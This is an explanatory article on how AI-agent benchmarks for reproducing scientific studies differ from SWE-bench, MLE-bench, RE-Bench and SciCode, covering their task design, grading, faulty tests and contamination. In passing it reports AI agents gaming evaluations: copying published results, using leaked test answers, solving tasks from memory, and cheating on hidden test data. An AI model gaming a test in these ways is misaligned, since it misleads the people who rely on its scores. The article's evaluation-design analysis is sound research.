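# How benchmarks of AI agents on scientific reproduction differ from coding and machine-learning engineering benchmarks

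## What it means for an AI agent to repeat a study

Benchmarks of scientific reproduction are standardized tests of whether an AI system can obtain a published result again by valid means. The system receives some combination of the paper, its data and its code, works on a computer for minutes or days, and submits numbers, programs or a written verdict for scoring. Researchers have built such tests since about 2024, in fields from economics to astrophysics.

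A matching number alone is little evidence that an agent repeated a study by valid means, because the paper already contains the number. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early versions of its test, the AI systems could see the original results and often just copied them.

### Agents, scaffolds and tasks

These benchmarks test agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools. An agent reads a file, runs a command, gets an error message, edits the code and tries again until it stops or runs out of time. The model relies on software called a scaffold to pass its commands to the computer, return the output, and supply instructions and memory. Claude Code and Codex are two commercial scaffolds.

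A score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic stresses in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. For example, Kohler and colleagues got better reproductions from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in an open-source scaffold than in OpenAI's own Codex, mostly because the model read and wrote far more text in the open-source scaffold, at a higher price.

A benchmark is a collection of tests called tasks, each with fixed inputs and a fixed criterion for success. Agents' results vary from run to run, so careful testers give them each task several times. The score then depends heavily on whether testers count success on at least one attempt or only success on every attempt. An agent that succeeds on three attempts in four will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time, but on all three only about 42% of the time (0.75 cubed). Someone who wants to rely on a single unattended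 run should look for the stricter figure.

### Three ways to repeat a study

"Reproduction" can refer to three different activities. Re-running means getting the published results from the authors' own code and data. It shows that the code produces those results, but not that the code is correct. Re-implementation means writing new code from the paper's description, which also tests whether the description is complete enough to follow. Replication with new data means testing the published claim on data that the original study did not use. Only replication gives evidence about whether the claim holds beyond the original sample.

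The less a second team can reuse, the harder the job gets, for people as well as machines. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, organized human analysts to recheck papers, and the results came back at least approximately for nearly nine papers in ten when the analysts had code and data. With data alone it was about seven in ten, and about four in ten when they had to rebuild the dataset from its sources too. (These were different papers in each group, so the comparison is rough.)

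Researchers have used "reproducible" and "replication" in conflicting ways. From the early 1990s, the geophysicist Jon Claerbout and his group at Stanford used "reproducible research" for work whose figures a colleague could rebuild with one command. Epidemiologists later reserved "replication" for independent studies with new data. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traced a direct swap of the two terms to a 2009 workshop paper on machine learning, whose author justified it only by writing "I think it reasonable." The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) used the swapped definitions for the badges it awards to papers, then reversed them in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020).

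Definitions of replication still differ. An ACM badge for "replicated" results now means that another team built its own programs. In the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), replicability requires each study to have obtained its own data. Dreber and Johannesson (2023), in *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics*, avoid this conflict by using longer names, and add a category for whether other reasonable analyses of the same data give the same answer.

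| Activity | What the second team reuses | National Academies | ACM, until May 2020 | ACM, since then | Dreber and Johannesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running | Authors' data and code | Reproducibility | Replicability | Reproducibility | Computational reproducibility |
| Re-implementation | Data and the paper's description | No separate term | Reproducibility | Replicability | Recreate reproducibility |
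| Replication with new data | The claim, and often the method | Replicability | No separate term | No separate term | Direct or conceptual replicability |

Several machine-learning papers about agents use "replication" to mean re-implementation. In machine learning and simulation work, the categories are also less distinct than they appear in the table, because running the experiment produces the data.

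### The parts of a task

Benchmark designers must decide what the agent sees, what stays hidden, where and for how long it works, what it must submit, and how the scoring works.

The kind of reproduction a task tests depends largely on what its designers show the agent and what they hide. If they withhold the code, the agent has to re-implement the study instead of re-running it. If they also mask the results, the agent can't copy them from the paper. Hiding answers properly is difficult, though. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of code for graphics chips in which the correct answers stayed in the chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

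Contamination occurs when a task's solution is in a model's training data or the model can find it during the test. Published studies are highly vulnerable because their results are public. Benchmark designers can block web access and choose papers that appeared after the model's training data ends, but they need to choose later papers once someone trains a newer model.

The environment is the computer the agent works on, including its installed packages, hardware and any internet access. An outdated package or a website that has since changed can make an agent fail even if it did nothing wrong. A time limit also restricts which kinds of study the benchmark can include, since some models take days to train.

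An agent may submit a number, a table, a folder of code or a report, and the instructions have to specify the submission exactly. Anthropic gives the example of tasks that ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the scoring program looks in one particular place. Some designers rerun the submitted code in a fresh environment and score only what that run produces. This catches results that depend on leftover files or on steps the agent did by hand, but someone still has to inspect the code because a program that only prints the right answer would pass.

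The oldest scoring tool is the test, a small program that runs the submitted code and checks its output. If the output is a number, the designers set a tolerance, which is how far it can be from the reference value and still count as correct. Miske and colleagues, for instance, accepted results within 15% of the original as approximate reproductions. Larger pieces of work need a rubric, a list or tree of weighted criteria. Checking a long rubric by hand is slow, so designers often use a model judge, a language model that decides whether a submission meets each criterion. It can assess work that a simple test can't, but its verdicts may change from one run to the next, and its designers need to compare them with those of human experts.

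An agent's results can be summarized in two figures. The partial score is the average share of credit earned across tasks, including unfinished ones. The full-success rate is the share of tasks on which the agent meets the benchmark's threshold for a complete reproduction. The two can differ widely. An agent that earns 60% of the credit on every task has a partial score of 60% and quite possibly a full-success rate of zero.

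Zhu and colleagues put two conditions on any such benchmark. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and it should pass only if it solved the task. Benchmarks violate both conditions too often. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because doing nothing counted as correct whenever the customer's request was impossible.

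### One invented study as six different tasks

Suppose a team of hydrologists puts thermometers in thirty streams. They throw out the readings from hours when a sensor was out of the water, average the rest by day, and fit a straight line of water temperature against air temperature. The slope is 0.42, so the water warms by 0.42 °C for each degree the air warms. A benchmark designer could turn this study into at least six tasks.

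The smallest is a single-step coding task. The agent writes one function from a description of the cleaning rule and doesn't calculate the slope. Tests then run the function on a few short files with known answers. If none of those files contains readings from a sensor out of the water, a function that skips the cleaning passes. Zhu and colleagues describe the same kind of flaw in a real benchmark, where random negative inputs were no use for testing a function that turns every negative number into zero.

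In a re-running task, the agent receives the team's code and data, gets the code to work on a new machine, and reports the slope. It can get full marks without understanding the study. If the hydrologists mistakenly averaged the readings before removing the bad ones, the agent repeats the mistake and loses no marks. It may also copy the slope, 0.42, from an old log file without running anything, unless the designers removed the log.

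If the agent instead receives no code, it must rebuild the whole study and is graded with a rubric. The rubric might give 3 points for the cleaning code, 3 for the model, 2 for a program that runs to the end, and 2 for a slope close to 0.42. An agent whose program crashes before it fits the line can still earn 6 of the 10 points for its code. A model judge that only reads the code may also give credit for a cleaning function that the main program never calls.

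A hidden-number task tests the result more strictly but doesn't check how the agent got it. The agent receives the data and a copy of the paper with the result, say 0.42, blanked out wherever it appears, and submits a single number. With a tolerance of 15%, anything from 0.357 to 0.483 passes. An agent that forgets to clean the data and also fits the wrong line might still pass with 0.40 because the two errors happen to cancel. An agent that remembers the number from the original paper would also pass without calculating anything.

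Conversely, a careful agent might make a defensible choice that the hydrologists did not make, arrive at 0.50, and fail. Competent people disagree about such choices. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, 2026), at least five analysts per study used the original data to reanalyze one claim from each of 100 studies, and only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a tolerance. A hidden-number task is fair only if the paper specifies the analysis closely enough that a good reader would arrive at the same number.

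For a test on new data, the agent has to find or receive temperature records from other streams, repeat the analysis, and decide whether the claim holds. Suppose the criterion is a statistically significant slope in the same direction, and the agent leaves the new air temperatures in Fahrenheit. If the true slope is 0.42, the agent will calculate 0.23, but the slope will still be positive and its statistical significance will be the same, so the agent will reach the right verdict with the wrong slope. A yes-or-no verdict is also easy to guess, because an agent that always answers "yes" is right whenever the claim holds.

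Even when humans do the replicating, the replication rate depends heavily on how success is judged. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, 2026) reports rates from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen ways of judging success.

A "beat this score" task needs a different target, since a slope is not a score. If the hydrologists' line predicts the next summer's water temperatures with an average error of 1.3 degrees, the designers might ask the agent for a smaller error on readings it cannot see. The agent could then get full credit by predicting from the date and the previous day's water temperature, without using air temperature or learning anything about how streams respond to warming air. It could also cheat by tuning its model on the test readings, if it can reach them. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) guards against this by keeping the test data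 away from the working agent, having a separate agent compute the score, and having another check the record of each run for signs of gaming.

### Why reproduction serves as a test of research ability

Reproduction suits benchmarks because the answer is known before the test begins. If an agent proposed a new theory of stream temperature, experts would have to judge it and might well disagree on its quality. If it reports a slope, a computer can quickly check it against the known answer. Getting to that slope still involves a fair sample of researchers' daily work, such as reading a method section, sorting out files, choosing a statistical model and noticing that a result looks wrong. Agents that can reproduce studies would also have a practical use. Kohler and colleagues note that human reproduction projects have needed hundreds of trained researchers to cover a negligible fraction of the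 published literature.

But the target is only a published result, and it may be wrong. If the score measures agreement with the paper, an agent that finds the hydrologists' mistake and reports a corrected slope of 0.35 will lose credit even though its answer is right. In *ReplicatorBench*, Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that benchmarks built only from papers that reproduce or replicate cannot show whether an agent would recognize a claim that fails.

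Even a well-designed benchmark of this kind leaves out other parts of research. The hydrologists had to decide that stream temperature was worth studying, choose the thirty streams, and probably abandon a few ideas that went nowhere. The agent inherits those decisions. It also knows from the start that this data and this method lead to a publishable result, which the hydrologists did not know when they began taking measurements. A perfect score would show that an agent can carry out research that someone else has already thought through. It would take a different kind of test to show whether the agent could choose a good question or find something that nobody knew.

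## Coding and machine-learning engineering: SWE-bench, MLE-bench and RE-Bench

The best-known benchmarks for AI agents set engineering tasks that don't involve a scientific paper. In SWE-bench an agent repairs real software, in MLE-bench it enters past data-science competitions, and in RE-Bench it has a few hours to improve machine-learning code. In all three, a computer can check whether the agent met the goal, and the agent can use almost any method to meet it. This choice of method is the main difference from reproducing a study, where the agent also has to get the method right.

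### Repairing software: SWE-bench

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users of an open-source program report bugs and request features in messages called issues. Somebody then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it into the official version if they approve. Careful programmers add tests to the pull request to show that it solves the problem. GitHub therefore already held many thousands of problems, each with a human solution and a way to check it.

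SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks selected from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. A pull request qualified only if the maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue, and it changed the project's tests. At least one of the new tests also had to fail without the human fix and pass with it.

The agent receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it was before the fix. On average, the codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, and the human solution changed 33 lines, so finding the code to change is a large part of the job. The agent submits a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The grading program applies it and runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The first set failed before the human fix and must now pass. The second set passed both before and after the human fix and must still pass, to check that the patch broke nothing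 else. A patch that fails any test gets no credit, so a SWE-bench score is the share of issues the agent fully resolved.

In one task, a function in the algebra package SymPy crashes when given the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The issue shows the crash, and the hidden test calls the function on the same expression and checks the answer. Any patch that produces the right answer without breaking anything else passes, even if it looks nothing like the patch a human wrote.

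The best model in the original experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. It wrote each patch from files that a search program had picked because they looked relevant, rather than working as an agent. By August 2024, agents that could explore the code and run it had reached 20%.

### Why OpenAI made the Verified subset

Flaws in the tasks caused some of the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning package scikit-learn. A user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test passes only if the function prints a warning that the setting will be removed, in the exact words the maintainers chose in a later discussion that the agent could not see.

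OpenAI had 93 programmers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people on each, and threw out a task if any one of them found a serious problem. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution, and many tasks had both faults. OpenAI picked 500 of the remaining tasks and called them SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, its main model at the time, scored 33.2% on the new set with the best scaffold, compared with 16% on the full benchmark. The new set contained more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the programmers had mostly removed impossible tasks.

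The Verified tasks are still fairly small. The programmers estimated that fewer than one in ten would take an experienced engineer over an hour, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says the benchmark mainly tests fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

For about a year and a half, nearly every major model launch came with a SWE-bench Verified score. OpenAI then audited the benchmark again, reviewing the 138 of its 500 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

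The most common flaw was a test that depended on a detail the issue never mentioned. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function named "get_annotation". An agent can fix the problem completely and still fail because it gave its function another name. Another task came from a pull request that fixed three problems, and its tests check all three even though the issue given to the agent describes only one.

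OpenAI also found that the models had been trained on some of the answers. It had GPT-5 prompt three other models about each task for up to 15 turns to test what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced the human-written fix from a fragment of one issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, including the line numbers. These are the worst cases, but every model tested showed some memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to stop too.

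The latest scores are hard to reconcile with the audit. OpenAI considered 82 tasks (59.4% of the 138 audited, and about 16% of the benchmark) extremely difficult or impossible for any model or human. Yet R&D World (2026), in a table compiled in June from the developers' own documents, lists a score of 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. A model with that score fails only 22 or 23 tasks, so it must pass at least about 60 of the 82. Some of those tasks may be easier than the reviewers thought, since a model can sometimes guess a missing name from the style of the surrounding code. The more worrying explanation is that models solve some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included the software version that introduced a setting the task didn't mention.

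OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. Some had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, which Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates to July 2026, five months after it was made. He criticizes OpenAI for not saying which tasks were broken. He also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published SWE-bench scores despite acknowledging signs of memorization in footnotes.

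Developers now disagree about whether to report the SWE-bench Verified score. Anthropic still reported it in June 2026. But the coding company Cognition left every version of SWE-bench out of the main table in *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), its announcement of a new model that November, and included five newer coding benchmarks. The best scores on those five ranged from 47% to 77%, so the benchmarks could still distinguish strong models from weaker ones. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the scores of Claude Mythos 5 and its sibling Claude Fable 5 differ by half a percentage point, or two or three tasks.

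### Would the maintainers accept the patches?

A patch can pass every test and still not be good enough to merge. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches as they would in their normal work. The patches were written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and nearly all had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. To adjust for the maintainers' rejection of merged patches, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

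Even after this adjustment for strict reviewers, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. They often objected to style, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Other patches broke something elsewhere or didn't properly fix the bug, and the tests hadn't caught it.

Agents may be able to write acceptable patches more than half as often as their scores suggest. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the complaints. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the fraction could be quite different for the models of late 2026.

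METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a good patch. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's count of flawed tasks. However, the sample was small, and METR's maintainers judged particular patches, while OpenAI's engineers considered whether the tests could reject a correct patch that an agent might write.

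### Entering old competitions: MLE-bench

On Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions, competitors train a model on data that includes the answers, then submit predictions for further data whose answers the organizers withhold. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into tasks for agents. Agents start these tasks from scratch, whereas an earlier benchmark, MLAgentBench, provided a simple working solution for each of its 13 machine-learning tasks and counted how often an agent improved on it by at least 10%.

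The agent receives the competition's description and data, and has 24 hours on a computer with one graphics processor. It submits a single file of predictions. Kaggle often keeps the real test answers secret even after a competition ends, so in those cases Chan and colleagues split the public training data again, usually setting aside a tenth of it as a new test set. A grading program calculates the competition's own metric on the held-out answers. It then looks up where that score would have placed on the human leaderboard, and awards a medal by Kaggle's rules:

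| Medal | Under 100 teams | 100–249 teams | 250–999 teams | 1,000 teams or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | Top 40% | Top 40% | Top 100 | Top 10% |
| Silver | Top 20% | Top 20% | Top 50 | Top 5% |
| Gold | Top 10% | Top 10 | Top 10, plus 1 per 500 teams | Top 10, plus 1 per 500 teams |

The headline figure is the percentage of attempts that win any medal.

In one of the competitions, entrants tell icebergs from ships in satellite radar images. The metric is log loss, an error measure that heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions, so lower is better. Giving every image a 50% chance of being an iceberg yields a baseline log loss of 0.693. Since 3,330 teams entered, the top 16 earned gold, and *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists the cut-off as 0.114. In another competition, to predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, the baseline is 1.096 and gold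 required only 0.984. In the paper's calculation, a gold medal meant covering 84% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score in the first competition and 10% in the second. A medal therefore shows how an agent ranks against people who worked on the same problem, but is a poor measure of how good its predictions are. An agent can also use newer tools than those people had. In a competition from 2013, for example, it can use methods invented since then.

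In MLE-bench, predictions must come from a model that the agent built, because a language model might otherwise fill in answers from memory. Agents also may not look up solutions online. One program searches the agent's logs for violations, and another compares the agent's code with 50 popular public solutions and disqualifies anything too similar. To test whether memory still helped, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognize. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. This is good evidence that memorization didn't help GPT-4o, but it can't rule out memorization in later models.

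In the first MLE-bench experiments, the scaffold mattered about as much as the model. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions that repeatedly prompted the model to improve its solution until time ran out. With two general-purpose scaffolds, it won medals in 4.4% and 0.8% of attempts, partly because it tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes. Adding a second graphics processor or removing the only one made no clear difference. The best result was 16.9%, from OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE.

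By February 2026, the top entry on the leaderboard at OpenAI's *MLE-bench* page had scored 77.8%, but it carries a warning that the agent used leaked test answers. The best entries without that warning won medals in 61.3% of attempts, with about 80% on the easiest competitions and 40% on the hardest. One of the leaks is in a competition where the agent has to predict whether strangers on the internet will grant a request for a free pizza, and the data include a field for the giver's name. OpenAI knows about these faults but has put off fixing them until a second version, because a fix would invalidate the existing results. For now, new entrants must still include the faulty competitions in their scores.

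Researchers who build agents were still using MLE-bench in autumn 2026, though often only part of it. Some have moved away from counting medals, because medal counts favour occasional excellent results and ignore everything below the cut-off. In *MLE-World* (2026), for example, one agent won gold twice as often as another (11.8% against 5.9%), but the second agent produced valid submissions more often (96% against 78%) and its average position on the human leaderboards was about ten percentile points higher.

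*ScienceFlow* (2026) reports an agent that won a medal in at least one of three attempts in 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72%. That figure is not comparable to the 61.3% on the leaderboard, which is an average over single attempts.

### Improving research code: RE-Bench

METR's RE-Bench has only seven tasks, but they are closer to the daily work of an engineer at an AI company. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of such benchmarks, describes the tasks as machine-learning problems in which the agent tries to reduce a model's error or a program's running time. The agent starts with a working but mediocre solution and has several hours to improve it. In most of the tasks, it can run the scoring program at any time to check its progress.

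Seconds and error rates can't be averaged, so METR converts each result to a common scale:

normalized score = (agent's score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

The starting score is that of the solution the agent receives, and the reference score is that of a strong solution the agent doesn't see. Suppose the task is to reduce a model's error, and the error is 2.5 for the starting solution and 1.7 for the reference solution. An agent that reaches 2.1 scores (2.1 − 2.5) / (1.7 − 2.5) = −0.4 / −0.8 = 0.5. An agent that changes nothing scores 0, and one that reaches 1.5 beats the reference solution and scores 1.25. The first improvements are usually the easiest, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that the agent did half the work.

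RE-Bench became well known for comparing agents with human experts. In the original 2024 paper, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts at the tasks. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours in total, which could be split over several attempts with only the best one counting, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents progressed quickly and then leveled off, at about two hours according to CodeSOTA's *RE-Bench* page.

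Newer models perform far better than those agents. METR still runs the seven tasks as part of its work on how long a job AI agents can complete, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page has converted the results to passes and failures. o1-preview, from 2024, passed about 1% of the time, GPT-5 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62%, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, 97%. The strongest models of late 2026 are more capable still, so the seven tasks are of little use for comparing them. The pass rates don't establish how agents now compare with the human experts, because they leave out the size of each improvement, which is what METR compared when it gave both sides more time.

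### What these scores leave unmeasured

In all three benchmarks, the agent tries to pass a test or improve a number, and it can usually measure its progress, which makes trial and error a good strategy. In SWE-bench, it can run the project's existing tests and write new ones. In MLE-bench, it can hold back some of the training data and check its predictions against them, although the official checking tool only reports whether a submission file is valid. In most RE-Bench tasks, it can ask for its score.

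Trial and error works much less well in a reproduction task with hidden results. In the invented stream study from the previous section, water warmed by 0.42 °C for each 1 °C rise in air temperature. Suppose an agent cleans the data one way and gets 0.50, then cleans it another way and gets 0.42. It sees no score for either attempt, so it has to decide which is right from the paper and the data. An agent can beat the best human score on Kaggle, but a reproduction has to match the original result, so 0.50 is wrong even though it is higher.

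General benchmarks also don't measure whether an agent can follow somebody else's method. An agent that predicts the hydrologists' water temperatures with a large ensemble of decision trees might win a Kaggle medal without calculating the slope they published. This freedom makes sense for software, since users rarely care which file contains the fix. PaperBench, by contrast, gives an agent credit for carrying out the steps in a paper.

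Reproduction benchmarks also need to treat missing information differently. When a SWE-bench test depends on something that the issue doesn't mention, auditors treat the task as broken and try to remove it. Papers, however, often leave out details. The hydrologists might write that they removed readings from sensors out of the water without saying how they recognized them. A good reader could work it out, perhaps from the sudden daily swings in temperature that appear when a sensor sits in the air, and this kind of inference is much of what makes reproduction hard. Some gaps in papers are as impossible to fill as the missing function name in the Pylint task, so the designer of a reproduction benchmark has to supply that information while leaving the gaps that a competent reader could fill.

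A high score on these benchmarks is not evidence for or against a scientific claim. A patch that passes its tests shows that the software now behaves as the tests require. A gold medal on MLE-bench shows that a model predicts well on one set of held-out data. For example, a model predicting which requests for free pizza succeed could do well by using a field that names the giver. Scores on tasks taken from scientific papers have the same limit if designers score only the final metric.

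## Single analysis steps: SciCode and ScienceAgentBench

SciCode and ScienceAgentBench test whether a model can write code for one step of a study, such as calculating a quantity or training a model. People who know the answer describe the step, and the model writes the code without seeing the paper. A SciCode problem requires a series of short functions, and a ScienceAgentBench task requires one complete program.

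### How SciCode divides up a calculation

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao et al., 2024) contains 80 problems from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, mostly taken from scripts that scientists use in their own work. Scientists rarely publish such scripts, so they are less likely to be in models' training data. The problems are divided into 338 parts. Half of the problems have three parts or fewer, and the longest has fifteen. The test set has 65 problems with 288 parts. The other 15 problems, whose solutions are public, are used for development.

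For each part, the model gets a description, the code from the earlier parts, and the first line of a Python function with a list of its inputs and outputs. It then writes the function. Testers can also give it background, which is a scientist's short explanation of the theory and formulas, and can replace its earlier functions with correct ones. In the standard setup they do neither, because this is closest to how a scientist would use the model. Berkeley Lab's *About SciCode* explains that the lab does supply the background, to give small models a better chance, since the test then depends less on knowing the science.

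As in SWE-bench, hidden tests check the code. Most run a function on chosen inputs and compare its output with that of the scientists' solution. Others compare the output with a known scientific result. For example, a simulated two-dimensional magnet should lose its magnetization at a temperature of about 2.269 in the problem's units.

A model solves a main problem only if every function passes and the combined program works. Later functions usually call earlier ones, so one wrong function can make the final result wrong. The share of main problems solved is therefore much lower than the share of functions that pass. If a model had an 80% chance of getting each function right, independently of the others, it would solve 51% of the problems with three functions and 3.5% of those with fifteen.

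In the first experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 26.0% of the parts but only three of the 65 main problems (4.6%). When given the background, it solved eight. The models wrote each function in a single attempt and couldn't run their code, so these scores are for models without an agent's tools.

### A published problem: Haldane's material

One SciCode problem comes from a 1988 paper in which the physicist Duncan Haldane described a material whose electrons hop between the sites of a honeycomb lattice. With some settings, the material conducts electricity along its edges but not through its interior. An integer called the Chern number is 1 or −1 for these settings and 0 otherwise.

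The model has to map how the Chern number varies with two settings. One is the ratio m/t₂, where m is an energy offset between the lattice's two kinds of site and t₂ is the strength of the electrons' longer hops. The other is φ, an angle attached to those hops.

1. The first function builds the Hamiltonian, here a 2×2 matrix that determines an electron's possible energies at a given momentum **k**. Its most important ingredient is d₃ = m − 2t₂ sin φ · Σ sin(**k**·**b**ᵢ), where the **b**ᵢ are the directions of three longer hops.
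2. The second function divides the range of momenta into a grid. For each grid cell it calculates F, a measure of how much the electron's quantum state twists around the cell's edge, and adds up the results to get the Chern number, c = (1/2πi) Σ F.
3. The third function repeats this for N values of m/t₂ between −6 and 6 and N values of φ between −π and π. The example tests use N = 40, so the finished map has 1,600 entries.

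A physicist can check the map against theory without a reference solution. When m is zero, the Chern number should be 1 for positive φ and −1 for negative φ. The border between the conducting and non-conducting regions should lie at |m/t₂| = 3√3 |sin φ|, which has a maximum of about 5.2.

Suppose a model writes a plus sign instead of the minus sign in d₃. This has the same effect as reversing φ, so every 1 on the map becomes −1 and vice versa. In the standard setup, the second and third functions then give wrong answers too, even if the model wrote them correctly. If the testers supply a correct first function, only the first part fails, and they can see where the mistake is.

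### Faulty tests and the plateau in SciCode scores

Scores on whole problems were still low in 2025. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public ranking of agents that also lists the cost of each run. The best score on its *SciCode* page is 9.2%, or six of 65 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini reached it with a simple scaffold called Scicode Zero Shot Agent, for $1.74 in total. In two other scaffolds, the same model solved four problems for $166 and three for $46. New models are no longer added to the ranking.

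Artificial Analysis runs its own SciCode tests and, as Epoch AI explains, reports the share of subproblems solved. By July 2026, the leading models in these tests all scored between 56% and 60%, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than its predecessor.

Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, traced much of this plateau to defects in the benchmark. They worked through all 65 test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which could make a correct solution fail. Of the 64 problems they kept, 58 had at least one defect of that kind. They dropped the other problem because its instructions didn't determine a single answer.

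The Haldane problem had several defects. The model has two energy bands with opposite Chern numbers, and the instructions didn't say which band to use, so a correct solution for the upper band would fail. The grid method gives Chern numbers that are close to integers but not exact, and the test compared them without rounding. The test also required every entry in the map to match, although valid methods can disagree near the border on such a coarse grid.

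Elsewhere, a reference solution had a sign error. One test depended on a particular sequence of random numbers, and another required more precision than ordinary computer arithmetic provides. Only someone who knows the science would notice most of these faults.

Hu and colleagues repaired the problems and tested twelve models on both versions, with background, using SciCode's own prompts and no agent scaffold. The share of whole problems solved rose from 9–27% to 69–92%. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 92.2%. They also ran some models on the repaired problems without background:

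| Whole problems solved | Original, with background | Repaired, with background | Repaired, without background |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.3% | 90.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.2% | 87.5% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.0% | 78.1% | 57.8% |

Better tests account for only part of the rise. GPT-5.5's total went from 13 problems to 25 when Hu and colleagues regraded its old answers with the repaired tests, and to 58 when it answered again with the repaired instructions. Hu and colleagues say they added only what a well-posed problem needs. That is clearly right for the choice of band, which no reader could guess. It is less clear for two problems whose instructions had lost the leading digits of the electron's charge, a constant that any physicist can look up and any strong model should know. The audit's reviewers were also all its authors, and most scores come from single runs.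 But these doubts are small compared with a gain of at least 53 percentage points for every model.

The plateau is also mild evidence that the models hadn't memorized SciCode's answers, because a model that reproduced a faulty reference solution from memory would have passed the faulty test. This seems to have happened on some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

The mistakes that models still make without the background also matter for reproduction. In one problem, the instructions give an unusual version of an equation for simulating flows, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 all replaced it with the textbook version. They got it right when the background repeated the equation where they needed it. An agent that makes this mistake could easily reproduce a standard study but fail on one that changes the standard method.

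### ScienceAgentBench: a complete program for each task

*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 102 tasks from 44 peer-reviewed papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geographical information science, and psychology and cognitive neuroscience. Graduate students turned well-documented examples from the papers' released code into tasks, and nine experts checked that the tasks were realistic. Since each task is based on a code example, an agent can complete it without reproducing the paper's main finding.

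The agent gets a short instruction, the data and a description of the files. Testers can add up to three pieces of expert advice, such as a formula or the name of a suitable software package. The agent must submit a single Python program that does the whole job, from loading the data to saving the result. The grading software installs the packages the program needs, runs it and records four measures:

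- **Valid execution** means that the program runs without errors and saves a file under the right name.
- **Success** means that the output meets the task's own criterion.
- **Code similarity** is a score for how closely the program resembles the reference program, based on a language model's numerical representation of the code. A successful program automatically gets full marks.
- **Cost** is the average price of the model's work on a task.

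The criterion for success varies widely between tasks. In one task, the agent analyzes motion-sensor data from a sleeper, and its estimates of when the person fell asleep and woke must be very close to the reference values. In another, it trains a model to predict whether drugs are toxic and whether US regulators have approved them. The model must score at least 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Any method that reaches 0.77 passes, so the agent is as free to choose its approach as a competitor on Kaggle.

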